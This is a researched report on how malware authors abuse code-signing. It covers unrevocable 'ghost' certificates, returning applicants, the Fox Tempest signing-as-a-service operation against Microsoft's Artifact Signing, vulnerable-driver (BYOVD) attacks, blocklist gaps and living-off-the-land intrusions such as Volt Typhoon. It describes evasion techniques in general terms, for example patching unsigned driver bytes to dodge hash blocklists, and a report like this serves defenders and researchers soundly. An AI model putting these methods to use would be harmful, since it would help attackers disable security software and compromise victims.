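Some of the missing revocations are no longer possible because the intermediate certificate needed to sign them has expired. A CA usually signs publishers' certificates with an intermediate certificate, which is signed by its root key and has its own expiry date. The CA must also sign its revocation lists and online status responses to prevent forgery, and Windows by default expects that signature to come from the same intermediate certificate.

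Once an intermediate certificate expires, the CA can no longer use it to publish a revocation that Windows will accept. The CA may no longer have the private key either, because a European standard that some CAs follow requires them to destroy the private keys of expired intermediates. The signature on timestamped malware stays valid, since all the certificates were in order on the day someone signed it. Zhao and colleagues call abused certificates in this situation "ghost certificates".

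They found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates (38.96%) met the conditions. The issuer's certificate had expired for 3,545 of these and had been revoked for 35, and 411 came from CAs that had closed down, such as StartCom, and no longer published revocation information. Some certificates fall into more than one group. The researchers inferred this from the CAs' published records and did not test each certificate, but a major CA confirmed that an expired intermediate certificate had prevented it from revoking certificates they had reported.

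In 2016, a certificate authority (CA) issued a certificate that was used to sign more than 60 harmless programs before it appeared on malware. Shortly before the certificate expired, someone used it to sign a file linked to the hacking group APT27. The CA confirmed that it could not revoke the certificate. Windows blocks the APT27-linked file, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passes signature verification.

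The researchers attribute ghost certificates to the design of the system, not to negligence by CAs. That fairly explains why a CA can never revoke a certificate if its abuse is discovered too late. But each of these certificates was revocable at some point, and earlier detection would have prevented the problem. The design also doesn't explain why about 61% of the unrevoked certificates were left in place, since those did not meet the ghost conditions.

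The proposed remedy is for CAs to sign revocation notices with a certificate outside the chain used to verify publishers, and for Microsoft to change Windows to accept these notices. CAs could then replace the key for revocation notices whenever they needed to, even after the original intermediate had expired. Without some such change, the number of ghosts will keep growing, because every intermediate certificate eventually expires.

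### Applicants who come back

Revoking a certificate withdraws that credential but doesn't stop its holder from applying for another. To exclude the holder, the certificate authority has to recognise the same person when they apply again, as an AI company must after it suspends an account.

It would be unfair to deny a firm a new certificate just because its old one was stolen. The CA/Browser Forum's rules let a certificate authority (CA) issue a new one to the victim of a documented theft if the firm shows that it now protects its keys properly. If the CA knows of two thefts from the same firm, it must refuse unless a software supplier expressly authorises the certificate. The rules also bar anyone the CA finds to have signed malware intentionally, so the CA has to record why it revoked each certificate to distinguish these signers from theft victims.

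Impersonation makes attackers even harder to exclude. If an impostor gets a certificate in a real firm's name, banning that name shuts out the innocent firm, and the impostor can switch to another name.

Zhao and colleagues describe an applicant who obtained 16 more certificates from Sectigo after it revoked the first two. Sectigo had backdated that first revocation far enough to invalidate every malware signature made with those two certificates, but it eventually revoked only seven of the later 16. In all, the 18 certificates were used to sign 171 malicious files.

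Each of the 18 certificates had its own key, so comparing keys would not have connected them. But they carried only three names, all registered in one country, and the researchers grouped them because the names were similar. Sectigo could probably have made the same connection from its own records, either when the new applications came in or when it revoked the first pair.

An applicant can also go to a different CA. The rules require each CA to check only its own list of past abuse, and recommend that it also consult an outside database of suspected offenders. Of the 3,484 groups of abused certificates that each seemed to belong to one holder, 1,255 included certificates from more than one CA. Not all of these holders were returning offenders, since a firm that had several keys stolen would also count.

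Zhao and colleagues reported their findings to the 20 CAs with the most abused certificates. Sectigo, GlobalSign and Entrust confirmed the abuse and revoked the certificates. Some CAs said they had already tried using past patterns of abuse to flag suspicious applicants, with limited success.

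## Did identity checks and three-day certificates prevent abuse?

Identity checks and three-day certificates made some kinds of abuse harder but did not prevent it. Microsoft's Artifact Signing service verified applicants' identities, kept their private keys in its own hardware and issued certificates that lasted only 72 hours. A criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest used false identities to create more than 1,000 certificates, and ran a business signing other criminals' malware. It operated for about a year before Microsoft seized its website in May 2026.

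### What Artifact Signing was designed to prevent

Microsoft introduced the service in 2024 as Trusted Signing and renamed it Artifact Signing in January 2026. According to Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management*, a guide to the earlier version, the service creates and stores publishers' private keys in hardware modules, and publishers cannot export them. This protects against the kind of key theft suspected in the Stuxnet case, but an attacker could still take over a publisher's account and request signatures through it.

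The short lifetime was meant to make revocation less damaging. The service renews each customer's certificate daily, so each certificate covers roughly one day's signing. Suppose a publisher signs one release a day for 30 days, and an intruder uses its account to sign malware on day 12. If all 30 releases carry the same one-year certificate, a hard revocation invalidates all of them. With daily certificates, Microsoft can revoke only the one from day 12, and the publisher loses one release. Microsoft no longer has to choose a revocation date partway through a certificate's life, which CAs have often done badly, but it still has to find out which days the intruder signed on.

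The signature on timestamped malware stays valid after the 72-hour certificate expires, unless Microsoft revokes the certificate. Microsoft lists one Fox Tempest certificate as first seen on 18 March 2026 and last seen on 11 May, 54 days later, but the list does not show whether Windows still accepted the signature by then.

Microsoft also signs programs without seeing them. *Simplifying Code Signing for Windows Apps* (2026), a post by annilayan on Microsoft's security blog, explains that the publisher's computer sends only the program's hash, which keeps the program confidential. The service therefore cannot scan a file for malware before signing it, so Microsoft depended on checking the applicant beforehand and watching for abuse afterwards.

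### What applicants had to prove

Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the set-up guide for the service, gives the requirements as of May 2026. For a publicly trusted certificate, an organisation had to provide:

- its legal name, address and official business identifier;
- its website, and email addresses at which it could receive a verification link;
- a named representative, who had to prove their own identity with a government-issued document.

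Microsoft could ask for further documents less than 12 months old, such as a business registration or proof of domain ownership. The process took up to 20 business days, sometimes longer. According to Microsoft's *Artifact Signing FAQ*, free and trial cloud subscriptions were not eligible.

Microsoft also limited the service by country, which should have stopped applicants from choosing a country with unreliable company records. In July 2025 only US and Canadian businesses were eligible, according to West Wind, a software developer's blog. By May 2026 the service also accepted organisations from the European Union and the United Kingdom. Fox Tempest seems to have got round the limit, since Microsoft thinks it very likely that the group used stolen identities based in the United States and Canada.

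Descriptions of these identities vary. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest*, the company's announcement of its lawsuit, describes both invented identities and impersonation of real organisations. The court's opinion mentions shell companies and forged government IDs, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026), a post on a legal blog. The group had hundreds of accounts and may well have used all of these forms of false identity. None of the sources gives the number of applications Microsoft refused, so it is impossible to tell whether the identity check stopped most impostors or hardly any.

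### How Fox Tempest sold signatures

Microsoft dates Fox Tempest's signing service to at least May 2025 and first saw its website on May 29. Microsoft began tracking the group in September 2025, and a seller who worked with it had traded in certificates since at least 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool*.

Criminals had got past Microsoft's checks before May. In March 2025, the technology news site Techzine reported that malware signed through Trusted Signing was circulating, including Lumma Stealer, which steals passwords and other data. Either other groups were abusing the service too, or Fox Tempest started earlier than Microsoft knows. ChannelE2E's *Malware Code-Signed Using Microsoft Trusted Signing Service* cited convenience as the reason for the switch to Microsoft, after unclear changes to extended-validation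 certificates.

Fox Tempest's customers uploaded their malware to its website and got it back signed. The group kept control of the certificates and the cloud accounts behind them. In its complaint, Microsoft counted more than 580 fraudulent tenants. A tenant is a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that normally belongs to one organisation.

Microsoft reports prices of $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, with faster service for those who paid more. (Infosecurity Magazine gives the top price as $9,500.) Even the lowest price is at least ten times what underground sellers generally asked for an ordinary certificate in 2017. The increase suggests that valid signatures had become harder to get, but the comparison is rough because Fox Tempest was selling a managed service, and some of its customers were ransomware groups that could afford far more than the average malware author. Its order form also offered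 extended-validation certificates, which Artifact Signing does not issue. The seller may have used the term loosely, or may have had certificates from other companies.

The best-documented customer is Vanilla Tempest, a group that extorts money with the Rhysida ransomware. From June 2025 it used Fox Tempest to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, which it promoted through online ads. The installers contained Oyster, a program that gives attackers remote access to a computer, and in some cases the attackers then deployed Rhysida.

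Microsoft also names three other groups that used the signed malware in attacks, Storm-0501, Storm-2561 and Storm-0249. Cryptocurrency payments connect Fox Tempest to people who deploy the INC, Qilin and Akira ransomware, which suggests a business relationship but doesn't show which attacks used a fraudulent signature. In its announcement, Microsoft reports thousands of infected machines but doesn't estimate how many of those infections would have failed if the malware had been unsigned.

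The figure of 1,000 certificates is easy to misread because the service renews certificates daily, so one honest customer could go through 365 in a year. Fox Tempest's 1,000 certificates average about three a day over the 341 days between the first sighting of the website and Microsoft's lawsuit, and fewer than two for each of the 580 tenants. Both totals are minimums, so the per-tenant average is rough, but it suggests that many tenants never passed the identity check or did not last long after passing it. The number of false identities that Microsoft accepted would be a much better measure of how well the check worked.

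### Microsoft's measures and the group's responses

Microsoft detected Vanilla Tempest's campaign in late September 2025 and disrupted it in early October, according to The Hacker News' *Rhysida Ransomware Campaign* (2025). It revoked more than 200 certificates, and Expel, a security firm that followed the campaign, found in *Certified OysterLoader* that Microsoft had revoked most of them before the attackers could use them on malware. This was a success, and much faster than the weeks or months that researchers had measured at other CAs. Microsoft must have had some way to recognise bad certificates before they appeared on malware, perhaps by linking one fraudulent account to others.

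Expel saw no sign that the Rhysida group had stopped using Microsoft's signing service. ITPro's *A notorious ransomware group is spreading fake Microsoft Teams ads* reported that the group might use several certificates on the same day, and that it kept getting new ones as issuers revoked the old. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft found that the group, which it calls Vanilla Tempest, had also used signing services from SSL.com, DigiCert and GlobalSign.

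In January 2026, when Microsoft made the service generally available, annilayan assured developers that any attempted abuse would be "quickly identified and contained". By then, Microsoft had been tracking Fox Tempest for about four months. In February, after Microsoft had disabled accounts and revoked more certificates, the group began giving customers access to ready-made virtual machines at an outside hosting company, where they could have their files signed. (Infosecurity Magazine dates this move to January.) Microsoft judged that the change made Fox Tempest's service easier for customers to use and improved the group's security.

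Microsoft then sued in New York on 5 May 2026 and obtained a court order three days later. With the help of hosting companies, it seized the website, shut down hundreds of virtual machines and blocked access to the group's code. It also removed about 1,000 accounts. On 22 May the court granted a preliminary injunction that barred the defendants from using Artifact Signing or trading in fraudulent certificates. According to internetcases, the court noted that the October 2025 revocations had not stopped them.

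The four defendants are unnamed, and Microsoft was still working with the FBI and Europol to identify the people behind the group. An order against unidentified people is hard to enforce. The order's more useful part is probably the instruction to the domain registrar and the hosting company, both known businesses, to keep the group from controlling its web address.

At a press briefing on 18 May, Microsoft's investigators reported a significant fall in certificates made by Fox Tempest, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The investigators had been posing as customers, and the seller would no longer sell to them. But the briefing came less than two weeks after the lawsuit, and a drop in Microsoft certificates could also mean the business was moving elsewhere. Microsoft did see the group try to transfer its operations and customers to another company's signing service. It expected the operators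 to try to rebuild, and said it was working with other signing services to make that harder.

### Microsoft's low share of abuse in earlier data

The 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues appears to support Microsoft's approach. They compared the certificates each CA issued for malware with those it issued for harmless software. Sectigo, COMODO and WoSign had a much larger share of the abuse than of the legitimate market. Microsoft's share of the abuse was unusually small, and the researchers suggested that the company may have been very effective at preventing abuse.

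That finding provides little evidence about Artifact Signing. The harmless programs in the comparison date from 2000 to 2023, before the service existed, and the malware collection ends in October 2024, seven months before Fox Tempest's website appeared. Most of the Microsoft signatures were presumably on its own software and drivers it had approved. A CA that mainly signs its own products will have a low rate of abuse however well it checks outside applicants. Once Microsoft offered certificates to the public, it faced the same impostors as other CAs.

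Among the ten largest CAs, the same researchers found no significant relationship between the price of a one-year certificate and the number of certificates abused. Ten CAs are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result gives no reason to think Microsoft could have solved the problem by charging more.

### What three-day certificates changed

The short lifetime did change the criminal market. In 2017, a seller could hand over a certificate with no further involvement. Expel points out that a three-day certificate is not practical to buy and resell this way. Artifact Signing customers also never receive the private key, so they can't pass it on. Fox Tempest had to sell signing as a continuing service, which meant maintaining accounts, running servers and dealing with customers.

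This kind of business is easier for customers to use but easier to disrupt. If 40 buyers each have their own certificate, investigators have to find all 40. Fox Tempest's customers depended on one supplier, so Microsoft could interrupt many of them at once by seizing a website and shutting down the machines behind it.

Short lifetimes also limit what an intruder can gain by breaking into an honest publisher's account. The intruder can't export the signing key, so they can sign malware only while they have access to the account. They can keep signing until somebody notices, because the service issues new certificates to the account every day. Once the publisher or Microsoft removes their access, the signing stops, whereas a thief with a copied key can continue until the certificate expires or the CA revokes it.

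None of this does much to stop someone who enrols under a false name. Applicants who deceive CAs already tend to choose short-lived certificates, and a three-day certificate that renews automatically works about as well for them as a longer one, as long as the account stays open. When Microsoft closes the account, the applicant needs another identity to enrol again, and Fox Tempest had hundreds of identities.

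An identity check that looks at one application at a time is poorly suited to stopping such a group, because a stolen identity may have good records. The group's behaviour was better evidence of abuse. Microsoft found that all the signing used an email address supplied by Fox Tempest and came from a very small number of internet addresses, which would be odd for hundreds of unrelated businesses.

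## Why do signed drivers with known flaws still get loaded?

Windows checks who signed a driver and whether anyone has changed it since, and a genuine driver with a security flaw passes both checks. Microsoft also keeps a blocklist of dangerous drivers, but it updates the list slowly and holds some entries back, because blocking a driver can stop a customer's hardware from working.

### Why attackers who control a computer want a driver

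Before Windows required signed drivers, malware authors often wrote rootkits, which run in the kernel (the core of the operating system) and hide an intruder's activity. ESET's *EDR killers explained* describes rootkits as largely rare in cybercrime today. Many attackers now bring somebody else's driver instead of writing a rootkit.

Attackers take a genuine, signed driver with a known flaw, install it on the victim's computer and use the flaw to act with the driver's privileges. Researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver", or BYOVD. The victim doesn't need to have owned the product the driver came from. Even if the publisher fixed the flaw years ago, attackers can still use the old version because its signature is still valid.

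Only an administrator can install a driver, so the attacker must already control the computer. According to *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (Monzani, Parata and colleagues, 2026), that control is not enough because Windows protects some processes, including Microsoft Defender and parts of other security products, even from administrators. Code in the kernel can override that protection.

According to ESET, ransomware groups prefer to switch off security software just before they start encrypting a victim's files. Encryption changes many files in a short time, which the software is likely to notice. The groups also release new versions of their programs often, and hiding each one would take a lot of work. ESET calls the tools that switch off the software "EDR killers", after endpoint detection and response, the type of product they disable.

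Security products are a good source of drivers that attackers can abuse. An antivirus program may need a driver that can stop malicious processes, and if the driver doesn't limit which processes it will stop, an attacker can use it to stop the antivirus program.

### How many tools and drivers attackers use

In March 2026, ESET counted almost 90 tools for disabling security software in active use. Of these, 54 relied on a total of 35 different signed vulnerable drivers. Another seven were scripts, and 15 were freely available programs, such as tools made for removing rootkits. A small but growing group interferes with security software without touching the kernel.

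Thousands of legitimate drivers have flaws. Blocking just these 35 would disable more than half of the known tools, though perhaps not for long. One commercial tool switched drivers with little change to the rest of its code. The ransomware group Warlock has used at least nine drivers, and in recent attacks it sometimes brought dozens of tools to a single intrusion.

Most attackers do not need to find a flaw themselves. ESET knew of no public demonstration code behind 24 of the 54 tools, which implies that the other 30 were adapted from published code. Attackers can also buy a finished tool for hundreds to thousands of dollars. ESET strongly suspects that AI helped write some of the recent tools, including one of Warlock's, but says that no forensic marker reliably identifies AI-written code.

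Attackers can also evade a blocklist of file hashes by altering a driver without invalidating its signature. Check Point Research's *Silent Killers* (2025) describes a campaign that used version 2.0.2 of Truesight, a driver from an Adlice security product. The earliest attacks, in mid-June 2024, used the original file. About a month later the attackers switched to altered copies, and the researchers found more than 2,500 of them. The attackers changed only a few bytes that the signature does not cover, so each copy had a new file hash but kept its valid signature. A defender who listed bad files by hash would have needed a separate entry for every copy.

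The attackers used the driver to stop security software and then installed a program that let them control the computer remotely. About three quarters of the victims were in China. The figure of 2,500 refers to files, not infected computers.

### A search for flaws nobody had reported

Monzani and colleagues looked for driver abuse that security companies had missed. Analysts often run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what they do. Most sandboxes monitor applications but not the kernel. When malware used one vulnerable driver to stop Microsoft Defender, public sandboxes recorded that the driver had loaded but not what it did afterwards.

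The researchers first divided these attacks into five stages:

- the malware puts a driver on the disk, or finds one already there;
- it loads the driver;
- it communicates with the driver;
- it gets the driver to act, through one request or several;
- the driver does something visibly suspicious, such as stopping a protected process.

They then built a sandbox that monitors activity from the hypervisor, the software layer underneath a virtual machine, where malware inside it can't easily interfere. They tested it on two groups of signed drivers. The first came from Microsoft's blocklist and LOLDrivers, a public catalogue of vulnerable drivers. The second had no reported flaws but used functions that attackers commonly abuse. For each driver, the researchers ran programs that other analysts had seen write it to disk.

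| | Known vulnerable drivers | Drivers with no reported flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Programs run | 2,995 | 5,784 |
| Programs that loaded a driver | 1,471 | 1,412 |
| Programs with suspicious driver activity | 304 | 442 |
| Drivers in the test, grouped by name | 162 | 611 |
| Drivers that loaded | 106 | 118 |
| Drivers with suspicious activity | 44 | 48 |

Monzani and colleagues checked by hand and reported seven previously unknown vulnerable drivers to Microsoft and the drivers' makers, a firmer result than the 48. In the second group, 442 programs showed suspicious activity, but 391 of them showed only an unusual way of handling memory, which can just be poor programming.

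The study's summary also makes the experiment sound larger than it was by citing 8,779 malware samples that load 773 drivers. Of those samples, 5,530 had been flagged by fewer than six antivirus engines, and the researchers treat these as potentially harmless. Only 224 of the drivers actually loaded.

However, the sandbox probably missed a good deal of abuse. It does not track every change to kernel memory, because tracking them all would make it too slow. Most of the known vulnerable drivers that showed no suspicious activity have flaws that involve such changes.

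One of the drivers the researchers confirmed was hard to classify. It seemed to have been made to stop protected processes, but they could not tell whether its author meant any harm.

### Malicious drivers that Microsoft signed

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers also found deliberately malicious drivers that Microsoft's own approval programme had signed. The review failed in these cases, whereas a reviewer may have no way of knowing about the flaw in a genuine but vulnerable driver.

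Since 2016, Windows has generally required Microsoft's signature on new drivers. To get it, a company must register with Microsoft, hold an extended-validation certificate and submit the driver. Microsoft's signing programme also checks the company's identity, scans every driver for malware and requires compatibility tests, according to the Microsoft blog post *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026). Unlike an ordinary certificate authority, Microsoft therefore examines the software before signing it.

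In June 2021, Karsten Hahn of the security firm G DATA found a series of malicious drivers named Netfilter that had passed this process. Microsoft admitted that it had signed them by mistake, according to The Record's *Microsoft admits to signing a malicious rootkit driver*. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Refining Third-Party Driver Vetting Processes After Signing Malicious Rootkit* (2021) reported that the drivers had circulated among gamers in China and that Microsoft had begun to revise its vetting.

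The following year, on 19 October 2022, three security companies told Microsoft that attackers were again using drivers it had certified. Microsoft (2022) found that several developer accounts had been submitting malicious drivers to get them signed. It had already suspended the accounts in early October, after another attempt on 29 September.

*Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling* (Brandt, 2023) reports that the security firm Sophos kept looking for malicious drivers and found 133, the oldest dating from April 2021. Microsoft had signed 100 of them, 17 had other signatures, and 16 were unsigned. Most of the 133 could disable security software, and the rest were rootkits.

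The way these drivers were made should have given Microsoft a chance to notice them. Sophos concluded that their author had run one driver through packers, programs that disguise what other software does. In some cases this produced dozens of variants, and the author could submit each one separately. Brandt notes that most legitimate drivers are not packed, so packing alone could have prompted a closer look.

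In July 2023, Microsoft blocked the drivers Sophos had reported. Microsoft (2023) attributed the problem to abuse of several developer accounts, which it suspended, and found no sign that anyone had broken into its own accounts. eSecurity Planet's *Malware in signed Microsoft drivers* had already criticized Microsoft for only suspending individual offenders. A suspended applicant can return under another name, as can happen at a certificate authority.

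Once someone finds a malicious driver, Microsoft can block it without harming honest customers. Blocking a vulnerable driver may disable equipment that people use.

### How Microsoft's blocklist works

Revoking the certificate on a vulnerable driver would often be too drastic. In Vumetric's *How Microsoft blocks vulnerable and malicious drivers in Defender* (2022), Microsoft's David Weston gave the example of a certificate leaked from a very large hardware company: "If we revoke that, everyone's devices may stop working." Microsoft therefore uses a list that blocks particular drivers, and considers how many devices would stop working before adding a driver to it.

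Windows checks the list before it loads a driver. An entry can identify a driver by its hash, or by a combination of its file name, version and certificate. The list covers malicious drivers as well as flawed ones.

Microsoft introduced its blocklist of vulnerable drivers as an option in Windows 10 version 1809, released in 2018. According to Microsoft (2022), the list was active only on computers that ran S mode, a restricted version of Windows, or used memory integrity, a feature that protects the kernel with virtualisation. The Windows 11 update of 2022 turned the list on by default for all devices.

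That same year, the security researcher Will Dormann found that many computers had an old copy of the list. The copy on a fully updated Windows 10 machine dated from 12 December 2019. Microsoft had claimed in 2020 that it sent the list to devices through Windows Update, but each computer kept the version that came with its release of Windows, according to The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS* (2022).

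MSPoweruser's *Microsoft addresses outdated driver blocklist issue in October 2022 preview updates* (2022) reported that Microsoft blamed "a gap in synchronization across OS versions" and issued a fix that October. By then the driver blocklist on those computers was 34 months old. The problem affected the people who had chosen the extra protection, and they had little reason to suspect that it was out of date.

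### How long a known flaw stays unblocked

Microsoft now updates the list with each major release of Windows, typically once or twice a year, and offers the latest version as an optional update. Suppose Microsoft approves new blocks at random times. A computer that relies on the regular releases will then wait an average of six months for each block if there is one release a year, or three months if there are two evenly spaced releases. Microsoft also takes time before that to learn of the flaw and decide what to do.

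Microsoft also leaves some known vulnerable drivers off the blocklist it sends to ordinary computers, to give publishers time to move their customers to a fixed driver. The list it publishes for administrators is usually more complete. Somebody registered this difference as a security vulnerability. Mondoo's *CVE-2022-50238* records the complaint that some entries were missing from the list on ordinary computers for longer than expected, and Microsoft's reply that the shorter list is meant to avoid compatibility problems.

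Windows can load a flawed driver even when Microsoft knows about the flaw, as it did with Truesight. Microsoft's blocklist already covered Truesight up to version 3.3.0, but only if the driver had one of certain certificates. Adlice had signed version 2.0.2 with a different one, so Windows still loaded it. After Check Point Research reported the problem, Microsoft added a block on 17 December 2024 that stopped all of the variants. That was six months after the first known attack and at least ten months after Adlice had fixed the flaw in a newer version.

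Check Point Research linked the campaign, with medium to high confidence, to a group called Silver Fox. In August 2025, its *Chasing the Silver Fox* (2025) reported that the group was also using a driver from another security product, WatchDog Antimalware, on fully updated Windows 10 and 11 computers. Microsoft had signed this driver, and nobody had previously reported its flaw, so the maintainers of a blocklist would not have known to include it.

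The longest delay in these sources involves an obsolete Microsoft driver. Its flaw had been known since 2010, but the driver was still not on the list when Monzani and colleagues found four programs abusing it. One possible reason is that Microsoft designed the list for other companies' drivers.

NVD's *CVE-2025-59033*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database, also warns that Windows may not enforce some types of entry on the list. Microsoft disputes this, saying the list is intended for use with memory integrity. That is hard to reconcile with the list being on by default for every device, including those without memory integrity. At the least, the list may protect a computer less than its owner would assume when it is switched on.

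### Exceptions for older drivers

Microsoft began to require its own signature on drivers in 2016, but it exempted some older ones. Windows continued to accept drivers signed with a certificate issued before 29 July 2015 if the certificate came from a certificate authority in an earlier scheme called cross-signing. Truesight 2.0.2 qualified, so even the latest version of Windows 11 would load it.

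Microsoft started cross-signing in the early 2000s. Certificate authorities issued the certificates, publishers kept their own signing keys, and nobody had to check that a driver was safe. Waxman acknowledges that this led to abuse and stolen keys. Microsoft ended the scheme in 2021, and all its certificates have since expired, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers signed under it.

In April 2026, Microsoft began to withdraw that trust in recent versions of Windows 11 and in Windows Server 2025. Under the new policy, Windows loads a driver only if Microsoft's programme has signed it or it is on an allowlist of reputable older drivers. The allowlist replaces a general exception for old drivers, and Microsoft chose what to include using two years of data on which drivers people used.

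On each computer, the policy starts in an evaluation mode, in which Windows records the drivers it would have blocked but still loads them. Enforcement begins after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server), as long as no such driver has loaded. If one does load, both counts go back to zero, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*.

This should prevent most unpleasant surprises, but a computer that regularly uses an unlisted old driver may never reach enforcement. It will then keep accepting all the other old drivers the exception covers, except those on the blocklist. Waxman does not estimate how many computers this will affect.

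On computers that do enforce the policy, attackers can no longer use a large supply of old drivers. But the policy doesn't block flawed drivers that Microsoft signed itself, such as the one from WatchDog. These are not rare. According to *Microsoft Defender Will Be Defended* (2022), researchers at the security firm Eclypsium found more than 40 vulnerable drivers in 2019, all certified by Microsoft.

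### Broken hardware or a longer delay

Blocking a driver can disable a computer's printer, network connection or graphics card, and in rare cases can crash Windows. The affected customers notice at once and know that an update caused the problem. Delay harms the smaller number of people whom attackers target, perhaps months later, and few of them will learn that an earlier block could have helped. This gives Microsoft a strong incentive to wait, even when waiting does more harm overall. None of these sources measures the harm from blocking or from waiting, so it is hard to tell how often waiting is worse.

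Much of the conflict comes from making one decision for every computer. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and ten of them need an old, flawed driver to run laboratory equipment. If Microsoft blocks the driver everywhere, the company can't use the equipment. If Microsoft doesn't block it, an intruder can load the driver on any of the 1,000 computers, including the 990 that don't need it. Blocking it on only those 990 would keep the equipment working and leave ten computers exposed.

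The evaluation mode introduced in 2026 works roughly like this, except that the ten could still load other old drivers besides the one they need. Microsoft could similarly take the blocks it currently holds back and enforce each one wherever the driver is not in use. Some customers would still have problems, for instance when they reconnected a device they seldom used, but far fewer than under a general block.

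For now, organisations that want the fuller list have to install it themselves. Microsoft recommends testing it first in a mode that only records what it would block. Dormann noted that many administrators may not know the tool for doing this, and The Stack warned that a careless administrator could block every driver. In practice, the fuller list is mainly an option for organisations with specialist staff.

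## How have ordinary administration tools been used in attacks?

Attackers have used ordinary administration tools to explore networks, take over more computers and keep their access, sometimes for years. Security researchers call this living off the land, which means carrying out an attack with legitimate tools that are already present or already trusted. The tools are genuine and correctly signed, and administrators often need them, so checks of identity and integrity give the same result whoever is using them. Defenders can tell an attacker from an administrator only by the context, such as who ran the tool, on which computer and at what time. (An AI company has a similar problem when a security tester and a criminal send a model the same request.)

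### Tools that work as intended

According to a paper from the technology company Broadcom, attackers have used ordinary administration tools for decades, especially on Unix systems, and such attacks later became more common on Windows. Using these tools saves attackers from writing their own malware and leaves less for antivirus software to find.

The publisher of a flawed driver can fix it, and Microsoft can block the old version, but with most administration tools there is nothing to fix. *Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021) studied how malware uses the tools that come with Windows and some other signed tools. Less than 2% of the uses it measured relied on a tool's unintended side effects. In nearly all the others, the malware used the tool for its normal purpose, such as changing a setting or stopping another program.

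Many organisations make this easier by trusting the tools everywhere. In joint guidance on living off the land, CISA (2024) and partner agencies from five countries describe a common misconception that a legitimate administration tool must be safe to allow across the whole network. Makers of security products may assume the same, and administrators who worry that a product will block their work ask for exceptions. CISA's own security testers often found such tools open to every user. The testers frequently lived off the land themselves, and defenders rarely noticed.

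### Volt Typhoon in US infrastructure

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. According to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from CISA and other agencies, the group broke into the networks of several US communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept access to some of them for at least five years.

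The group usually got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall, and then obtained an administrator's password. After that it rarely used malware. It logged in through real accounts and used tools already on the victim's computers, so the case combines a stolen credential with a misused trusted tool. The stolen accounts probably mattered as much as the tools, because an administration tool is of little use without administrator rights.

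Volt Typhoon also took care over when and how it used these tools, since only that context could have exposed it. Before an intrusion, it studied the organisation's staff and their usual behaviour. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would look odd. It deleted selected log entries. Once established, it did little except explore the network and refresh its access. In one network it probably copied the database of user accounts from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords current.

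The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. Its behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. In one confirmed case, it had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

The campaign's start date seems uncertain. Some footholds were at least five years old in February 2024, so they must date from early 2019 or before, but *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) puts the start in mid-2021. Intrusions are hard to date when the attacker leaves little malware behind and deletes logs.

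Volt Typhoon's campaign has not ended. In early 2024, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its connections. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group had already begun building replacements in late 2023 and relied on them more heavily after the disruption. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, who found this network, have notified hundreds of victims. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who say that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

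These newer findings mostly concern how the group reaches its victims, with less about which tools it uses once inside. But Black Lotus Labs repeatedly saw it target central management platforms, which administrators use to control many machines at once. The joint guidance warns that such products can run commands on every computer they manage. An attacker who takes one over can therefore do the same.

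### Criminals and remote-support software

Companies use remote monitoring and management (RMM) software to fix employees' computers from a distance. CISA's January 2023 advisory *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software* describes how criminals used two commercial RMM products, ScreenConnect and AnyDesk, to steal money from people who included US federal employees.

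From at least June 2022, criminals sent emails that appeared to come from a help desk. Recipients who followed the link or called the number in the email ran genuine remote-support software that connected their computers to the criminals. The criminals then persuaded them to log in to their bank accounts and altered the balance on the screen to make it look as if the victims had been refunded too much. The victims sent the supposed excess to the criminals.

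Antivirus software generally doesn't flag these products. The copies also ran without being installed, so a rule that covered only installation could miss them. In October 2022, about four months after a federal employee called one of the numbers, CISA found the campaign by reviewing traffic recorded by a government-wide monitoring system. It first identified suspicious activity on two agencies' networks, then related activity on many more.

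The method was still in wide use in 2026. *RMM Phishing Campaign Spans 46 Countries as Attackers Abuse Trusted IT Tools* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that the United States accounted for about 45% of one campaign's activity. Attackers now often install more than one product, so a defender who finds and removes one may wrongly think the incident is over. *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri, 2026) describes emails that led victims to install one remote-support tool, which the attackers used to add ScreenConnect as a second way in. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026) reports a case in which an intruder put four such tools on a single device.

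This kind of abuse should be easier to stop than Volt Typhoon's. The criminals have to bring their own remote-support software, and a company that knows which products it uses can block all the others. Volt Typhoon used tools that come with Windows, and administrators can't do without many of them. Blocking other products helps less if the criminals happen to choose the one the company has approved. Their copy can then behave identically to the company's, and the main difference is whose server it connects to.

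### How common the practice is

Barr-Smith and colleagues made the most systematic count, though it covers malware files and not whole attacks. They gathered 31.8 million files, mostly from public malware collections, and obtained 16.0 million reports of what files did when run in a sandbox. They counted a file as living off the land if it ran at least one of the listed tools. On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware did so, ranging from 5.42% to 12.72% across collections. The share was 26.26% among files that published reports had linked to state-backed and similarly advanced groups, and 2.05% among harmless software.

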